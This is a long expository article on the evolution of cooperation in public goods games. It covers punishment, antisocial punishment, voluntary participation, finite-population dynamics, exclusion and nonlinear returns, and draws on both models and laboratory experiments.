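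μ·(r·c/N)·(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N−2).

For N = 5 and μ = 0.2, the lead is 0.26 when 35% of players are punishers and less than 0.01 when 80% are. It is small when punishers are common because almost every group then contains one anyway. Outbreaks of defection can still reduce the punishers' share even when they are a large majority, but the further that share falls, the more strongly selection restores it.

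The population now has two stable outcomes. In one, everyone contributes and punishes. In the other, everyone is a selfish defector, and reputation cannot help because there are no contributors to influence. The starting mix of strategies determines which outcome the population reaches. For these parameters, the boundary between starting mixes that lead to one outcome and those that lead to the other passes through a mix of about 34% punishers and 7% defectors. In simulations by Hauert and colleagues, a substantial range of starting mixes can lead to the cooperative outcome even when μ is very small. The range is widest under the replicator equation and narrowest under best reply.

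Contributors who cheat when they can get away with it make contributing more secure, because their opportunism gives punishers something to gain. Hauert and colleagues set aside the opposite kind of opportunism, in which defectors contribute when they notice a punisher, because its effects are less dramatic, although it seems the more obvious remedy.

With two stable outcomes, the result also depends on the population's history. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, show this with players who contribute and punish with certain probabilities. Without punishment, a well-mixed population switches between defection and cooperation at r = N. Suppose instead that N = 5, c = 1 and contributors punish half the time. A defector pays at most 0.4 per game in fines, and a punisher spends at most 0.4 imposing them. In a population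 of contributors, a rare defector pays 0.2 in fines on average, so cooperation survives until r drops below 4. In a population of defectors, a rare contributor spends 0.2 on average imposing fines, so defection survives until r rises above 6.

When r is between 4 and 6, a population keeps doing whatever it did before, a dependence on the past that physicists call hysteresis. Hintze and Adami confirmed it in simulations of 1,024 individuals whose probabilities of contributing and punishing could mutate. Their result also shows that punishment can hinder contributing. Between r = 5 and r = 6, contributing would spread from any starting share if nobody punished, but the cost of punishing allows defectors to persist.

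### What happens when people can punish

Toshio Yamagishi published the first public goods experiment with punishment in 1986. In this early form of pool punishment, as Sigmund and colleagues describe it, players first decided how much to pay into a punishment fund, and the size of the fund set the fine for whoever then contributed least to the public good. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 North American groups of four, and the main results held. The Americans cooperated more than the Japanese players when there were no sanctions, but the predicted difference in how much they paid into the fund did not appear.

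Most later experiments use peer punishment, following *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000). In that study, 112 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and the marginal return was 0.4, so r was 1.6. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in one order and some in the other. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each group member had given and could then assign points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

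Some students, the "partners", stayed in the same group. The computer put the others, the "strangers", in new groups every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment | Partners, no punishment | Partners, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Final round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

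The same partners played both with and without punishment. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of them gave everything, while 53% gave nothing in the last round without it.

A selfish player would not punish a stranger, because punishing costs money and any later improvement in the offender's behaviour would benefit other people. Strangers still had a tiny chance of meeting again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which nobody met the same person twice. Contributions hardly differed from those of the other strangers, and players still punished in the final round. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) confirmed that cooperation flourished when players could punish, even though they had no prospect of material gain from it, and broke down when they could not.

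Players who gave much less than the average of their group-mates received the most punishment points. Among partners, players who fell short by 14 to 20 tokens received 6.8 points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Punished players who had given less than 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89% of cases among partners and 78% among strangers.

### Where behaviour departs from the model

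In the replicator model, players learn only by copying those who earn more, so fines must reduce defectors' incomes before anyone changes strategy. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, however, groups that had played ten rounds without punishment raised their contributions in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had paid a fine, and groups that lost the option to punish cut their contributions at once. Many players evidently expected others to punish.

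Experience with the same group also mattered. In the last round, partners and strangers had the same incentives because neither would play again under those rules, but partners gave 18.2 tokens and strangers 12.3. Partners had had time to settle on a common standard, while strangers' contributions remained scattered over the whole range. The model cannot represent such standards because every contribution is either c or nothing and every defector pays the same fine.

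The willingness to punish did not come from copying successful players either. In their 2002 article, Fehr and Gächter treat emotions such as anger as the immediate cause of punishment. They asked 33 other students to imagine giving 16 tokens in a group where two members gave 14 and 18 and the last gave 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their anger towards the low contributor at 5.7 on average. When the others had given 3 to 7 tokens, the average was 3.8.

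Anger explains why punishers do not give up over ten rounds, even though mild contributors earn more, but not how people came to have a disposition that costs them money, which is the question the evolutionary model addresses. Sigmund and colleagues report that the usual answer is competition between groups, in which those with many punishers replace those made up of defectors. This requires limited exchange between groups, so it cannot operate in a well-mixed population.

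People can also teach one another to punish. In an experiment reported in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), successive "generations" of ten students played for ten rounds each. A fine was more effective when more players joined in imposing it. In one version, each generation left written advice for the next, and in the other, some members stayed on into the next generation. Over the generations, the groups learned to coordinate in punishing defectors. In the replicator model, punishers cannot pass on advice, and punishing spreads only if punishers earn more than the average payoff.

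### Fines on contributors

Punishers in the basic model never fine contributors, but some real people do. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and the marginal return was again 0.4. A player could spend one token to take three from another player in the rounds with punishment.

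In every city, players fined those who had given less than themselves, and the severity of these fines varied little between cities. Cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which is fining people who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, players fined generous group members about as heavily as free riders. Average contributions out of 20 tokens in seven of the cities were as follows.

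| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five, the difference was not statistically significant. Cities whose players spent more on antisocial punishment had lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

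The threshold for p needs only a small change to cover this. Players earn more by contributing if the fines for defecting exceed the fines for contributing by more than the net cost of a contribution. In this experiment, a player gains 0.6 tokens for each token held back. When a Boston player gave 11 to 20 tokens less than a group-mate, that group-mate spent 2.74 tokens on average to punish the shortfall. If all three group-mates had given that much more, the player would have been fined about 25 tokens after gaining only 6.6 to 12 by holding back, so free riding in Boston was clearly a mistake. Where contributors pay similar fines, the difference is smaller and players have less reason to contribute.

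Revenge is a likely motive. Players did not learn who had fined them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors. Across all cities, people who had paid heavier fines in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players may have wanted to dominate others, resented people who made others look bad, or tried to push moderate contributors to give more.

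Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations come from students in 16 cities and do not establish causation. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Balliet and Van Lange similarly found that punishment promoted cooperation more in societies where people trust one another. Informal fines thus seem to work best where people already have good laws and habits of cooperation, which limits their use as a substitute for either.

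### Does punishment raise incomes?

Higher contributions do not guarantee higher incomes, because each fine costs both the punisher and the punished player money. A contribution adds (r − 1)c to the group's income and a fine removes β + γ. With Hauert and colleagues' parameters, these amounts are 2 and 3, so a fine is worthwhile for the group only if it leads to at least one and a half additional contributions. In groups of five where half the players contribute and half punish, average income is −2, which is lower than under universal defection. Punishment pays off only if the threat of it later makes most fines unnecessary.

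Fehr and Gächter's results follow this pattern. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Partners with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth round, and strangers by the ninth. In the final round, partners with punishment earned roughly 20% more and strangers roughly 10% more.

Even these late gains fell well short of what higher contributions could have brought. In the last round, the partners contributed 18.2 tokens on average, which gave each player an income of about 31 tokens before fines, 41% more than the roughly 22 tokens without punishment. Fines and the cost of imposing them must have taken around half of that gain. In the model, these costs disappear once everyone contributes, but the experimental groups had not reached that point after ten rounds.

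More rounds should therefore help. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) let fixed groups play for 50 rounds, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis report that the option to punish raised cooperation and group earnings in that experiment. In *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter tells Bryner that this happened because freeloaders learned that there were punishers in the group, who then rarely had to act. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that earnings fell sharply in round 50, when players could defect or punish without fear of the consequences.

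A more recent experiment, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, compared fines with messages of disapproval, which cost nobody anything. Groups that used fines earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. Earnings then rose steadily in the groups with fines, stayed flat with private disapproval and fell with public disapproval.

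It is less clear that long-run gains would survive outside the laboratory. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the 50-round experiment limited how players could punish. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the computer shuffled the order in which contributions appeared, so players could not track one another from round to round or take revenge on a particular person, whereas people who know each other's names can carry on a feud.

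Another difficulty, raised by Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), is that laboratory players receive a fresh endowment every round, however much they lost to punishment in earlier rounds. In a band of hunters, a fight over shirking leaves both sides weaker for the next hunt. Punishment tends to be heaviest early on, when such losses have the longest time to accumulate, so they could cancel its later benefits.

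*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026), the widest comparison so far, suggests that there is no single answer. Rand and his co-authors varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on incomes ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Whether players could communicate was about three times as useful as any other feature for predicting the result. The next most useful features included whether players opted in to contributing or opted out, whether they could give part of their money, and how many rounds they played. None of these features appears in the replicator model, where the outcome depends only on fines, costs, group size and the interest rate.

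Results also depend on who joins groups with punishment. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated an earlier German experiment in seven European laboratories, with 1,008 participants. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group where members could fine and reward one another and a group where they could not. By the last round, between 64% and 97% had chosen the group with sanctions. Its members contributed more in all seven laboratories and earned significantly more in five. The result shows that many people will accept the risk of punishment when they have an alternative, but it does not isolate the effect of fines, because players chose their own group and could also give rewards.

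## What happens when players can both stay out and punish?

Fines protect contributors once punishers are common, but a few punishers achieve nothing among defectors. Loners break up universal defection without making contribution last. In 2005, James Fowler proposed that loners would displace defectors and punishers would then replace the loners. This works in finite populations where people rarely try new strategies at random. It weakens or fails when players may fine anyone they like, or when staying out pays too little.

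### Why an infinitely large population gives no clear answer

The voluntary game with peer punishment has cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers, who here always contribute. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) credits Fowler with the result but rejects two of his assumptions. In his model, a lone contributor could play the public goods game without partners, and so took no risk when everyone else stayed out. His punishers also fined cooperators for failing to punish, even when there were no defectors and nobody could have told cooperators from punishers.

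Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund corrected both points in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods* (2006). According to EvoLudo, Hauert's site of interactive simulations, they found that the population either settles into a stable mixture of cooperators and punishers or oscillates endlessly without punishers, depending on the starting mixture.

Rare punishers die out because they earn less than cooperators whenever there are defectors to fine. Suppose N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, and a fine β of 1 costs the punisher γ = 0.3. At the three-way equilibrium of the voluntary game, 27% of players defect, so a punisher earns 4 × 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.32 less than a cooperator. The cooperators' share stays constant there, so the punishers' share shrinks by a factor of about 25 every ten time units.

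Punishers deter defectors when they are common (with these fines, a share above 10% is enough), but, as in the compulsory game, stray defectors gradually reduce the punishers' share. Hauert and colleagues call the dynamics "structurally unstable", meaning that a tiny change in the equations can alter the long-run outcome. That outcome depends on how often stray defectors appear and on how chance changes the mix of strategies when they all earn the same. The replicator equation includes neither factor, so Hauert and colleagues turned to finite populations.

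### From single switches to long-run shares

In the model, M players copy one another's strategies, and they copy high earners more often. With a small probability μ, the exploration rate, a player instead picks a strategy at random. If μ is very small, each new strategy disappears or takes over before anyone experiments again, so the players nearly always all use the same strategy. The probability that a new strategy takes over is its fixation probability.

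Sigmund and colleagues give a formula for this probability under the curved imitation rule. If a single player adopts strategy l in a population that uses k, then

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[s · Σ (P_k − P_l)]).

The inner sum adds up the newcomers' disadvantage as their number grows from 1 to q, and the outer sum runs over q from 1 to M − 1. The number s measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. If both strategies always earn the same, every exponential equals 1 and ρ is 1/M. If the newcomers consistently earn less, the exponentials are large and ρ is tiny.

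The population's history is then a Markov chain, a series of jumps between uniform populations in which the next jump depends only on the current state. The stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. We can calculate it by requiring that jumps into each state balance jumps out of it.

Hauert and colleagues used a slightly different imitation rule, in which a player's chance of being imitated rises linearly with their payoff. For M = 100 and the parameters above, only these takeovers have a noticeable chance of success.

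| Current population | Newcomer | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.08 |
| Defectors | Loner | 0.25 |
| Loners | Cooperator | 0.07 |
| Loners | Punisher | 0.07 |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 0.01 |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 0.01 |

The last two values are 1/M because cooperators and punishers earn the same when there is nobody to punish. This also gives them the same chance against loners.

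Let C, D, L and P be the shares of time that the population spends with cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers. Newcomers of each type are equally likely, so the balance equations are

0.08C = 0.25D for defectors,

0.25D = 0.14L for loners, and

0.07L + 0.01C = 0.01P for punishers.

They give D = 0.32C, L = 0.57C and P = 5C. The shares add up to 1, so the population consists of punishers about 73% of the time. With unrounded probabilities, Hauert and colleagues get 72%.

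Punishers hold this lead because other strategies rarely replace them. Cooperators and punishers are equally likely to replace a population of loners, but defectors soon replace the cooperators. Only cooperators can replace punishers, and they can do so only through random drift.

The next table compares four versions of the game. Its last column follows from the shares, since in a uniform population a contributor earns 2, a loner 1 and a defector 0.

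| Version | Punishers | Cooperators | Loners | Defectors | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 0 |
| Voluntary, without punishers | – | 39% | 48% | 13% | 1.26 |
| Voluntary, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 1.81 |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% | 1.56 |

In the compulsory game, cooperators replace punishers by drift, defectors then replace cooperators, and the population cannot escape defection. In the voluntary game, loners allow it to escape, although they prevail only 9% of the time. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* likewise describes loners as a small but essential part of the system.

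Without punishers, average income is 1.26, above the loner's payoff of 1, whereas in the replicator equation it was exactly 1. Income is higher here because a finite population of cooperators can earn its full income until someone happens to try defecting.

Fining loners as well as defectors makes punishers more secure once they are common, but less likely to become common. The first punisher in a population of loners must pay 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to fine the other four group members, which cuts its chance of taking over from 0.07 to 0.005. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes almost no difference, because punishers can recognise these second-order free riders only when a defector is present, and punishers, cooperators and defectors rarely coexist if exploration is rare.

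In *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2019), Huhh recalculated the model with half the cost of punishing. This made little difference, as punishers and cooperators together held the population about 87% of the time, against 86% before. The size of the fine matters much more. When Huhh cut it from 1 to 0.15, defectors could take over from punishers. Punishers and cooperators also lost their hold when the loner's payoff was cut from 1 to 0.1, because loners then displaced defectors too slowly.

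### Punishers in the others-only game

Punishers might succeed because of small groups, where a player's share of the return on their own contribution at least equals what they put in. Sigmund and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the others-only variant, in which players get no return on their own contributions.

They also took the limit of strong imitation, in which players always copy someone who earns more and toss a coin when payoffs are equal. This reduces the fixation probabilities to a few simple values:

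- A defector always takes over from cooperators, and a loner always takes over from defectors.
- A defector never takes over from punishers, provided that the total fine (N − 1)β exceeds c. A punisher never takes over from defectors.
- Cooperators and punishers replace each other with probability 1/M.
- A cooperator or punisher takes over from loners with probability 1/2. The first contributor has no partner and earns σ, like everyone else, so a coin toss decides whether this player gives up or a loner joins in. Two contributors can play together and earn more than σ, after which the rest follow.

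A player who experiments picks each of the other three strategies with probability 1/3, so each jump has one third of these probabilities. The balance equations are

C/3 = D/3 for defectors,

D/3 = L/6 + L/6 for loners, and

L/6 + C/(3M) = P/(3M) for punishers.

The first two give C = D = L. Multiplying the third by 3M gives P = C + ML/2 = C(1 + M/2). The four shares add up to C(4 + M/2), which must equal 1, so C = 2/(M + 8) and

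P = (M + 2)/(M + 8).

With 100 players, punishers prevail 94.4% of the time, and the other three strategies prevail about 1.9% of the time each. Punishers therefore do not need groups in which a contribution by itself returns its full value to the contributor. They still need loners, since the stationary distribution in the compulsory version is again 100% defectors.

The punishers' share rises from 67% for M = 10 to 99.4% for M = 1,000, because drift takes longer to replace them in a larger population. The formula requires exploration to become rarer as the population grows, so this rise need not conflict with the unclear result for infinite populations. According to Sigmund and colleagues, the formula is a good approximation when the exploration rate μ is far below 1/M², which is one in a million for 1,000 players. Hauert and colleagues found in simulations that it also worked at rates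 around 1/M.

The formula also assumes that people try each strategy equally often. If they try punishing only a tenth as often as each of the other strategies, the same balance equations show that punishers still prevail 71% of the time at M = 100.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Pool punishers pay a fee G into a fund before the game, without knowing whether anyone will defect. Each of them raises the fine on every offender in the group by B. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to settlers paying a sheriff, and cite Elinor Ostrom's studies of villages that fund their own enforcement of rules for irrigation, fishing and mountain pastures.

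Pool punishers pay the fee G even if nobody offends. With r = 3, c = 1 and G = 0.2, a population of pool punishers earns 1.8 per player, while peer punishers with nobody to fine earn 2.

Cooperators don't pay the punishment fee, so they always earn more than pool punishers, unless the pool punishers also fine second-order free riders. In the strong-imitation limit, cooperators therefore replace pool punishers as easily as defectors replace cooperators. If pool punishers earn more than loners, the stationary distribution is 2/7 each for cooperators, defectors and loners and 1/7 for pool punishers. That share, about 14%, is far lower than the share of peer punishers.

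Fines on second-order free riders reverse this. Everyone can see who has paid into the fund, even when nobody defects, so cooperators who don't pay can be identified. If the total fine exceeds what an offender saves, neither cooperators nor defectors can invade, and the population consists of pool punishers 100% of the time. The same extra fines leave the peer punishers' share unchanged at (M + 2)/(M + 8), because nobody can tell that a cooperator won't punish until someone defects.

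Sigmund and colleagues also let the two kinds of punisher compete. Without fines on second-order free riders, peer punishers prevail, with a share of (3M + 6)/(3M + 23) in a population of M players, or about 95% when M is 100. When pool punishers can fine second-order free riders, they also fine peer punishers, who have not paid into the fund. The population eventually drifts from peer punishers to cooperators. Defectors and loners follow, and pool punishers can then take over permanently.

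When participation is compulsory, defectors prevail in both contests. Fining second-order free riders makes a population of pool punishers stable in this game, but it cannot help one form, because a population of defectors hardly ever stops defecting.

Pool punishment thus gives up some income for stability. It may also be harder to misuse. Sigmund and colleagues cite an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman in which players voted on whether punishers could fine anyone or only defectors, and antisocial punishment became very rare. Opportunists who would defect among strangers may also contribute if they see, before choosing, that others have paid into a punishment fund, although the model does not include such players.

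In an infinitely large population, pool punishers have the same difficulty getting started as peer punishers. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) shows that rare pool punishers cannot enter the cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners, because the fee for the punishment pool lowers their payoff and brings them no benefit.

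Sasaki and colleagues propose a reward fund as the missing step between defection and punishment. Some contributors pay into it, and all contributors share the enlarged fund, with a bonus for those who also pay for punishment. If the rewards are productive enough, rewarders spread first, then pool punishers replace them and the rewards disappear. This sequence also works when participation is compulsory, so in this model a society can escape defection without loners.

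### When people experiment more often

Random exploration is common in behavioural experiments, so the limit of very small μ describes them poorly. According to EvoLudo's summary of *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen and colleagues, 2009), cooperation and punishment require voluntary participation when exploration rates are low, but even a compulsory game can produce high levels of cooperation at moderate rates.

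Hauert and colleagues had noticed the same exception in 2007. They suggest that random switches continually supply defectors, which keeps punishers active and stops cooperators from undermining them. This explanation seems incomplete, since punishing each defector costs punishers money that cooperators don't spend. But random switches also supply new punishers, which can make up for the loss.

With random switching added at a small rate μ, the replicator equation for the compulsory game has a stable outcome in which about 37% of the population are punishers and nearly everyone else cooperates (for N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3). Halving μ halves both the number of defectors whom punishers must fine and the number of new punishers, so the share of punishers stays at about 37%.

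The population can still lose this balance if the punishers' share drops below about 16%, because the share then keeps falling and defectors take over. In a finite population with rare exploration, chance eventually pushes the share that low. More frequent exploration pulls it back towards 37% more strongly. Loners therefore matter most where players rarely explore, and the 100% defection in the table above need not occur in every compulsory game.

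### Fines on contributors and loners

The four strategies include only one kind of punishment, contributors fining defectors. Rand and Nowak (2011) let each player contribute, defect or stay out, and fine any combination of these three types, including none. This makes 3 × 8 = 24 strategies.

*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports that punishment no longer increased cooperation and that selection often favoured a substantial amount of antisocial punishment. Each strategy can now fine the one that would replace it. Defectors can fine loners, loners can fine contributors, and contributors can fine defectors, so the old cycle returns.

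*Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) reproduced this in simulations of 1,000 players. Without punishment, players stayed out about half the time and contributed about 20% of the time. With all 24 strategies available, they stayed out more and contributed less.

García and Traulsen (2012) traced the damage to fines on loners. Podder and colleagues report that, in García and Traulsen's model, contributors who punish defectors prevail if nobody can fine loners, even if defectors can still fine contributors. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which fining loners cut the punishers' share from 72% to 40%. Escape from defection therefore depends on whether players can stay out without being punished. A family that moves away may be able to do so, but a villager who ignores a communal project can still be punished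 by the neighbours.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) argues that modellers should include all strategies of equal complexity, because a hand-picked set can exaggerate the prospects for cooperation. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) had already followed this rule. Coordinated punishment emerged from the full set of strategies, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited its stability.

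Reputation is one remedy. Podder and colleagues gave each player a public reputation based on their last action: good for contributing, bad for defecting and intermediate for staying out. Groups stayed together for several rounds, and players could base their choice on their group's average reputation.

Reputation alone raised contributions to about 40% of all actions. Two strategies became common. Both stayed out when the group's reputation was poor, but when it was better, one contributed and the other defected. When the simulation also allowed every kind of punishment, contributing became the most frequent action and staying out became rare. Few players punished, and almost none fined contributors.

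The ranking of loners matters here too, because cooperation collapsed when they had a worse reputation than defectors. People could then no longer leave a bad group without harming their standing. The remedy also works only if everyone knows everyone's reputation without error, groups meet repeatedly, and random switches keep supplying a few punishers. These conditions fit a village better than a crowd of strangers. Podder and colleagues note that antisocial punishment was not significant in recent experiments where participants knew they were playing with people from their own village or small town.

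In *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (2026), Ohdaira lets cooperators, defectors and loners all punish, with a probability that depends on the gap between their own payoff and their opponent's. Ohdaira concludes that this solves the problem of antisocial punishment, but the players occupy ring-shaped lattices, so the result may not hold in a well-mixed population.

### What loners earn and whom they affect

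Hauert and colleagues imagine loners who gather mushrooms instead of joining a hunt, or who grow potatoes on their own plot instead of using a shared field. These loners support themselves and take nothing from the group. Mathew and Boyd objected in 2009 that the success of voluntary participation depends on such assumptions.

Villagers who don't help build a dyke are still protected by it, and they can earn σ elsewhere in the meantime, so staying out becomes a form of free riding that earns even more than defecting. If the dyke protects all N villagers equally and r < N, the first people to build it lose by doing so, and a population of loners no longer shifts back to contributing. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the effects of non-participants on others change the outcome.

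Some projects allow no exit at all. Hauert and colleagues give the preservation of the climate as an example and expect widespread defection there.

Whether voluntary participation helps can also depend on how much loners earn. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* adds an exit option to a model in which groups compete with one another. In groups of 80 to 120, voluntary participation increased cooperation only if loners earned between 0.8 and 1.0 in the model's units, with a peak at 0.95. Outside this range, compulsory participation produced at least as much cooperation.

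### Central authorities and exclusion

Second-order free riding disappears if everyone who joins must pay for enforcement. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) models an authority that charges each participant an entrance fee. The authority sets aside an amount δ per participant for fines, and the defectors split the total fine equally. In a group of five, a lone defector loses 5δ, while five defectors lose δ each.

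Sasaki uses the others-only game in an infinitely large population. With N = 5 and c = 1, defectors win the compulsory game if δ is below 0.2, and cooperators win if δ is above 1. Between these values, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. At δ = 0.4, for example, they need an initial share of about 64% to win.

When participation is voluntary, the outcome no longer depends on the starting conditions. Fines large enough to make cooperation stable in the compulsory game always lead to cooperation in the long run. Loners displace the defectors, and cooperators can then become the majority. The authority also fines neither contributors nor loners, which avoids the problem that Rand and Nowak found. The model assumes that an honest authority already exists.

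Exclusion changes the punisher's incentives more directly, because fewer people share the pool. Sasaki and Uchida study contributors who pay a cost for each defector they exclude. Suppose a group of five has r = 3 and c = 1, and excluding a defector costs 0.3, the same as a fine in the earlier example. A lone contributor who excludes four defectors keeps the whole pool of 3, after paying 1 to contribute and 1.2 to exclude them, and so gains 0.8. A lone punisher who fines the four defectors instead loses 1.6.

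Excluders can therefore invade a population of defectors even when participation is compulsory. In groups of this size, they can do so as long as excluding a defector costs less than (r − 1)c/(N − 1) = 0.5.

Excluders also resist second-order free riders. When excluders are rare, they earn more on average than cooperators, because many cooperators end up in groups where defectors take part of the pool, while excluders always keep defectors out. With a cost of 0.3, occasional defectors push the excluders' share towards about 21%, well above the 4.5% needed to keep defectors from spreading.

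This result holds only if people can recognise defectors at little or no cost. If excluders must pay to monitor everyone, cooperators who leave the monitoring to others earn more, and full cooperation becomes unstable. Excluders must also be able to remove several defectors at once, since removing one leaves too many others to share the pool.

Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, separate the freedom to join from the power to refuse entry. In their simulations, people consider the reputation of a group's members before they apply. Voluntary participation did not sustain cooperation when groups accepted every applicant, but ostracism did when all members had to approve a newcomer.

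*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) gives players no option to stay out and includes no other established mechanism that favours cooperation. Players first play a public goods game and then a second game in which the punishment fund is itself a public good. Costly punishment still evolves and promotes cooperation, so voluntary participation is one of several possible origins of punishment.

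### Choosing between rules in the laboratory

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had players choose between a game with sanctions and one without, in an experiment that Lo Iacono and colleagues later repeated. According to Sigmund and colleagues, most players at first chose the game without punishment but moved to the other after a few rounds.

Hauert and colleagues see this as support for their model. Someone who freely accepts the risk of a fine is unlikely to be planning to defect, so contributors can feel safer in such a group. The delay also fits a model of social learning, since players changed their minds only after some experience.

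However, the experiment does not test the model's main step, in which loners displace defectors, because players chose between two public goods games and could not stay out for a fixed payment. The move towards punishment must therefore have had another cause, such as players seeing that the other group earned more.

In an experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), players could stay out of a sanctioning institution and still benefit from the public good. As Sigmund and colleagues describe it, players first indicated whether they would join. The institution took effect only if everyone who had volunteered then confirmed, and it could fine only its own members. Outsiders could therefore free-ride without penalty, so the experiment resembles an international treaty more than the voluntary game.

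Gürerk and colleagues used only peer punishment. Sigmund and colleagues suggested offering pool punishment as well, and predicted that the choice would depend on whether players could fine second-order free riders. Sasaki and colleagues report that later studies are consistent with this prediction, with participants more likely to prefer pool punishment to peer punishment when such fines are possible.

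## How much depends on linear returns and a population of constant size?

The basic game assumes that every contribution adds the same amount to the pool and that the population stays the same size regardless of how much its members earn. Few real projects fit both assumptions. If later contributions are worth more than earlier ones, or a project needs a minimum number of contributors, cooperation can last without loners or fines. If low earnings shrink the population, groups get smaller, and contributing can become profitable again for much the same reason as when players opt out of the game.

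### When contributions differ in value

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, let each further contribution be worth w times the one before. (This w is unrelated to the one that measured how strongly payoffs influence copying.) In a group with n_C cooperators, the payoffs become

P_D = (r·c/N)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(n_C−1))

P_C = P_D − c.

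When w = 1, this is the linear game. A w below 1 means diminishing returns, or discounting. Yeast cells, for example, secrete an enzyme that breaks down food outside the cell. The first producer may save its neighbours from starving, but extra food is worth little to cells that already have enough. A w above 1 means synergy, as in chemical reactions whose efficiency rises faster than the enzyme concentration.

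A player with j contributing partners gains (r·c/N)w^j − c by contributing. Since j follows a binomial distribution in a well-mixed population, the average of w^j is

Σ C(N − 1, j) · (wx)^j · (1 − x)^(N−1−j) = (1 − x + wx)^(N−1),

and the average gain from switching to cooperation is

P_C − P_D = (r·c/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c.

As cooperators become more common, the net gain from contributing rises steadily if w > 1 and falls steadily if w < 1, so it changes sign at most once. The outcome therefore depends on whether a player gains by contributing when nobody else does (r > N, as in the linear game) and when everyone else does (r·w^(N−1) > N).

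| | Contributing does not pay when all others contribute | Contributing pays when all others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not pay when no others contribute** | Defection | Two stable states, all defectors or all cooperators |
| **Pays when no others contribute** | Coexistence of cooperators and defectors | Cooperation |

Coexistence requires w < 1, and two stable states require w > 1. Neither is possible in the linear game.

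With N = 5, r = 3, w = 1.5 and c = 1, a contributor loses 0.4 if no partner contributes and 0.1 if one does, but gains 0.35 with two contributing partners and about 2 with four. The average gain is zero at

x* = [(N/r)^(1/(N−1)) − 1] / (w − 1) ≈ 0.27.

Cooperation therefore spreads to the whole population once about 27% cooperate, and dies out below that share.

Much of this effect comes from the project being more valuable. Full cooperation earns each player 6.9, compared with 2 in the linear game. If r falls to 1.14 while w stays at 1.5, full cooperation again earns 2. Full cooperation is still stable, but cooperators need a starting share of about 90%.

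Discounting can preserve some cooperation only if a lone contributor gets back more than they put in. With N = 5, r = 10 and w = 0.75, a player gains by contributing as long as no more than two partners do. The population settles at 64% cooperators, and everyone earns 4 on average, although full cooperation would give each player 5.1. The situation resembles the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

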